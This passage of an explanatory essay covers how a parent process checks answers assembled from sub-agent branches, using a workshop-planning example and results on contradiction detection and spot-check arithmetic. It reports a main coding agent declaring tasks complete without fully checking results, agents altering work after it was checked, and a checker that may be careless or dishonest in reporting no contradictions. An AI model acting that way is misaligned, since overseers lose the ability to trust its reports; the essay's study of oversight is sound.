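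The number of combinations grows quickly, from 16 when four branches make two proposals each to 625 when they make five each. Merging in stages can reduce the work, since the parent can rule out a venue and caterer pair that doesn't work before adding travel options. But it shouldn't rule out a pair just for looking expensive, since a cheap travel option may still bring the whole plan within budget.

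## Can one check at the top find what the branches missed?

Once the parent has combined the branches' answers and repaired any conflicts it knows about, it can still test the result. An integration check is a test of the assembled answer against the requirements on the whole. There are three main ways to do one:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the product | Parts that fail when they work together | Faults in anything the tests don't try or don't look at |
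| Compute a stated quantity, such as total cost | A broken limit, or two reported figures that don't match | Anything the branches didn't report |
| Read the whole for coherence | Contradictions and gaps that nobody thought to test for | Whatever the reader overlooks |

### Running the product

Running a program can expose a mismatch that nobody predicted. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a case in which Kimi Code was rebuilding python-fsutil, a library for working with files. It assigned the code to some sub-agents and the tests to others without fully specifying what each function should accept and return. This led to the mismatch over file permissions described in the first section, and to tests that assumed different inputs from the ones the code accepted. The first test run on the combined work produced nine failures, which the main agent had to reconcile.

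It helped that different sub-agents had written the code and the tests. A single sub-agent would probably have used an integer for the permissions in both, and its tests would have passed.

A test run is useful only if someone checks all the relevant output. Kimi Code also had to translate part of bidict, a Python library for two-way lookup tables, with four sub-agents writing separate modules. The main agent checked the program's ordinary output and its exit codes, which show whether a program finished successfully. It had identified that its version simplified error messages and handled some command-line inputs differently, but it declared the task complete without checking the separate error-message channel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* counts 18 cases in which the main agent declared success without fully checking the combined result. In another seven, an agent changed the work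 after the check, so the check no longer applied to the final version.

The only way to fully test a workshop plan is to hold the workshop. The closest test available beforehand is to ask the venue to confirm a booking for 120 people, which would quickly reveal that the room holds 80.

### Computing a quantity

Adding up the workshop's prices takes no judgement, and the total of $66,000 is over the limit. Checks like this are very reliable where they apply, but they often don't apply. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) measured this on materials data with known errors. In one check, a program used physical relationships between quantities to compare a recorded value with the value implied by others in the same record. When it flagged an error, it was right 99.8% of the time. It caught 82% of the errors in records that included the necessary quantities, but most records didn't,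 so it caught only 33% of all errors. An audit by an AI model caught 72%, with more false alarms. Together, the two methods and a comparison between sources caught 81%.

A program can compare the number of seats with the number of meals only if the venue and catering branches report those numbers. If they do, it will find the mismatch between 80 and 120 immediately. Asking branches to report their assumptions therefore lets the parent replace some of the reading with simple comparisons.

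Some properties of a text can be computed too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks scientific papers, found 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. But other mistakes don't affect the numbers or references. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes how an audit of an AI-written paper found a misdescribed method and several hypotheses presented as findings, none of which a check of the numbers could have caught.

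### Reading an answer that was too large to judge

Someone who reads the whole plan can notice problems that nobody listed in advance. This is easy for the workshop, because the plan fits on a page. But in factored cognition, the overseer splits the question because the whole is too large to judge, and assembling the answer from branches doesn't make it easier to evaluate.

The overseer could give the assembled answer to a more capable AI system to check, but would then have to trust that system's judgement, which splitting the question was meant to avoid. Trust matters less when the system reports a contradiction, such as a guest count of 80 on page 12 and 120 on page 300, because a person can look at the two pages. But if it reports no contradictions, the person has no specific pages to check and can't tell whether the answer is sound or the system read it carelessly or dishonestly.

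#### Turning the tree into data

To address this problem, Ought proposed the command mentioned earlier, which turns the whole tree of questions into data for helpers to examine. Ought called this reflection. It also considered including the steps above the worker's own, which would let a worker who doesn't know which unit the parent wants look it up instead of asking.

Ought itself worried about a "bootstrapping issue", since reflection may need the very ability it is meant to supply.

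How serious this is depends on what the helpers have to find. Suppose the parent has to check whether every branch used the same headcount. Each helper can search one branch's notes for the number of guests, and the parent can compare the numbers, so no helper needs to understand the plan. But if the helpers have to find anything inconsistent, one reading the venue notes can't tell which of a hundred details matters to the caterer. Reflection should work well for problems that somebody can name, and less well for those that only someone reading all the notes would notice.

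### What summaries leave out

A checker who can't read everything may read a summary of each branch instead. For the workshop, the summaries might be "central venue with good reviews, $24,000" and "hot lunch on both days, $15,000". These summaries don't conflict, but they omit the headcounts, so no checker could discover from them that one price is for 80 people and the other for 120.

The problem gets worse in a deep tree, where each parent summarises its branches' summaries. If each summary keeps a given detail 80% of the time, a headcount gets through three levels of summaries about 51% of the time. The checker needs both headcounts to see the conflict, and if each is kept or dropped independently, both reach the top about 26% of the time.

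Summaries can also change facts. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a system that wrote a novel one chapter at a time and updated a summary after each chapter. In chapters 2 and 3, a magic stone sang when it met certain heroes. After several rewrites, the summary described the stone as humming and as having "never sung" for the main character. Chapter 8 then described the stone as singing for the first time since an event early in the story. This contradicted the earlier chapters, but a checker with only the summary would have had little evidence of the contradiction. Wan and Chen attribute the error to repeated paraphrasing rather than a lack of space, because the summary was 2,644 words long.

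Their own system keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unfinished plot lines, so changing one entry doesn't alter the others. In 100,000-word stories written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a judge model found 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with this system and 11.8 with a rewritten summary. The system could also search earlier chapters, so the entries account for only part of the improvement.

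Summarising can even introduce contradictions. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, report a rate of detected plot holes more than 50% higher in language models' summaries of stories than in the human-written originals.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

The overseer could also read a random sample of the original answers in full. Ten branches make 45 pairs. Suppose exactly one pair conflicts, and anyone who compares those two branches will notice. If the overseer compares m pairs at random, the chance of finding the conflict is

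m / 45.

Five comparisons find it 11% of the time, and a 90% chance takes 41 of the 45.

Spot checks work better when a problem is widespread. If one branch assumed 120 guests and the other nine assumed 80, nine pairs conflict, and five random comparisons find at least one of them 69% of the time.

The overseer can also check more pairs with the same amount of reading by comparing each branch they read with all the others they have read. Reading five branches this way covers ten pairs, while checking five separate pairs can mean reading all ten branches. If only one pair conflicts, an overseer who reads k branches has a k(k − 1)/90 chance of having read both sides. This is 22% for five branches and only 80% for nine, so an overseer who wants to be nearly certain has to read nearly everything.

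These figures assume a reader who never misses a conflict. If the reader detects a conflict with probability r, the chance of finding it falls to r × m/45. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model detected 75% of real contradictions that were explicit, but only 54% of those that required some reasoning. At the lower rate, a reader who compared all 45 pairs would still miss the conflict 46% of the time.

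### How well do models find contradictions in long texts?

Language models can now process much longer texts than a few years ago, and the best ones can connect statements very far apart. Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in stories of up to 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge model, reported all 120, including some about 101,000 words apart. In an earlier test, a weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones.

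The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the test doesn't show how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro would find subtle conflicts. The model also raised many false alarms. When Wan and Chen inserted consistent pairs of statements, it reported a contradiction of the type they were testing for in 25% of cases, and some kind of error in 79%.

#### Too many comparisons

Noticing one contradiction is easier than listing them all. When Wan and Chen had a model read whole stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and 9.3 in 100,000-word stories. Because the reports rose only two and a half times while the length rose five times, Wan and Chen concluded that the model was failing to list many of the errors in longer stories. They got around this by asking it to report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

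Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, studied a problem closer to that of separate branches, which is finding conflicts between policies that different people wrote. They planted 100 contradictions in the personnel policies of a local government. The policies contained 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. Their system works in stages:

1. A model adds a sentence of context to each clause.
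2. A search finds the 25 clauses most likely to contradict each one, which leaves about 31,000 pairs.
3. A small, fast model screens these pairs and keeps 490.
4. A stronger model judges each remaining pair, with five clauses of surrounding text on either side.

With GPT-5.1 as the final judge, the system found 76 of the 100 contradictions and raised 5 false alarms. When GPT-5.1 saw the two clauses without the surrounding text, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because an exception in the next clause resolved the apparent conflict. Giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions worked much worse. Two other models found over 90% of the contradictions this way, but fewer than 14% of the ones they reported were real.

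Conflicts between documents were the hardest to find. In the final stage, the models caught 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a single policy but only 55% to 59% of those between two policies. Conflicts between branches are more like those between two policies, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to what a check at the top would catch. Sami and colleagues also found five contradictions they hadn't planted. In one, two policies at the same university required different forms for the same discrimination report.

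#### Conflicts that appear only after combining facts

Some contradictions appear only when three or more passages are compared. In a test in *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), one memo might state that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she teaches on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third that the Algebra 101 teacher is scheduled for Friday at 2 p.m. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. Each set of 700 memos contained 15 false ones, and a model passed only if it identified exactly those 15. The memos came to about 65,000 tokens, short enough for all the models to read at once.

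GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on how it worked:

| Method | Sets solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the memos at once | 44% | $1.17 |
| Put the facts in a table and check them with a script | 100% | $0.58 |
| Send pieces of the text to further model calls and combine the results | 92% | $7.23 |
| Reread the memos or audit them in overlapping groups | 10% | $3.11 |
| Search for related memos | 6% | $2.77 |

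The other four models solved none of the sets by reading the memos directly. With the agent that let GPT-5.6 Sol build its table, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 64% and GLM-5.3 solved 58%.

The method that sent pieces to further model calls resembles Ought's reflection, since it stores the text as data and has helpers examine parts of it. Its 92% result suggests that the bootstrapping problem doesn't always make such a method fail. But these memos consist of simple relationships that fit into a table. A long argument would be much harder to reduce to a table without losing important details.

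#### Large codebases

A model that can search a codebase may not read all of it. *Antaeus* (2026) compared ways of finding security flaws in software. Agents free to explore inspected only some of the functions, and on average they found a given confirmed flaw again in fewer than 60% of repeated runs. A system that went through every function found it again in more than 85%, though it raised more false alarms. An agent that reports finding nothing wrong in a project may therefore have read only part of it.

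Models can also be poor at rejecting false alarms. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether they could tell valid comments on code from plausible but wrong ones. The baseline models accepted at least 88% of the valid comments but rejected only 2% to 21% of the wrong ones. Spotting the errors in those comments may require tracing how the code connects to the rest of the project. A parent that asks a second model to filter the first one's reports could therefore change parts that were already correct.

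#### Missing information

The way a model reads a scientific paper affects how many errors it finds. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when it reviewed each paper in one go, and 71.6% when it read one passage at a time, alongside the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions and claims. A summary can therefore help a checker who also reads the full text. Pooling the reports of six models raised the share of errors found to 83.3%.

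For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best AI review system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

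Neither study of planted errors counted false alarms, so the scores favour systems that report more problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges the same bias in its test on mathematics papers, where GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper and the other models reported 2 to 7. A parent that pools several models' reports would have to check every report.

Failures to detect deleted text matter most for implicit choices. If the workshop's final plan lists three prices but no headcount, the checker has to detect that the headcount is missing.
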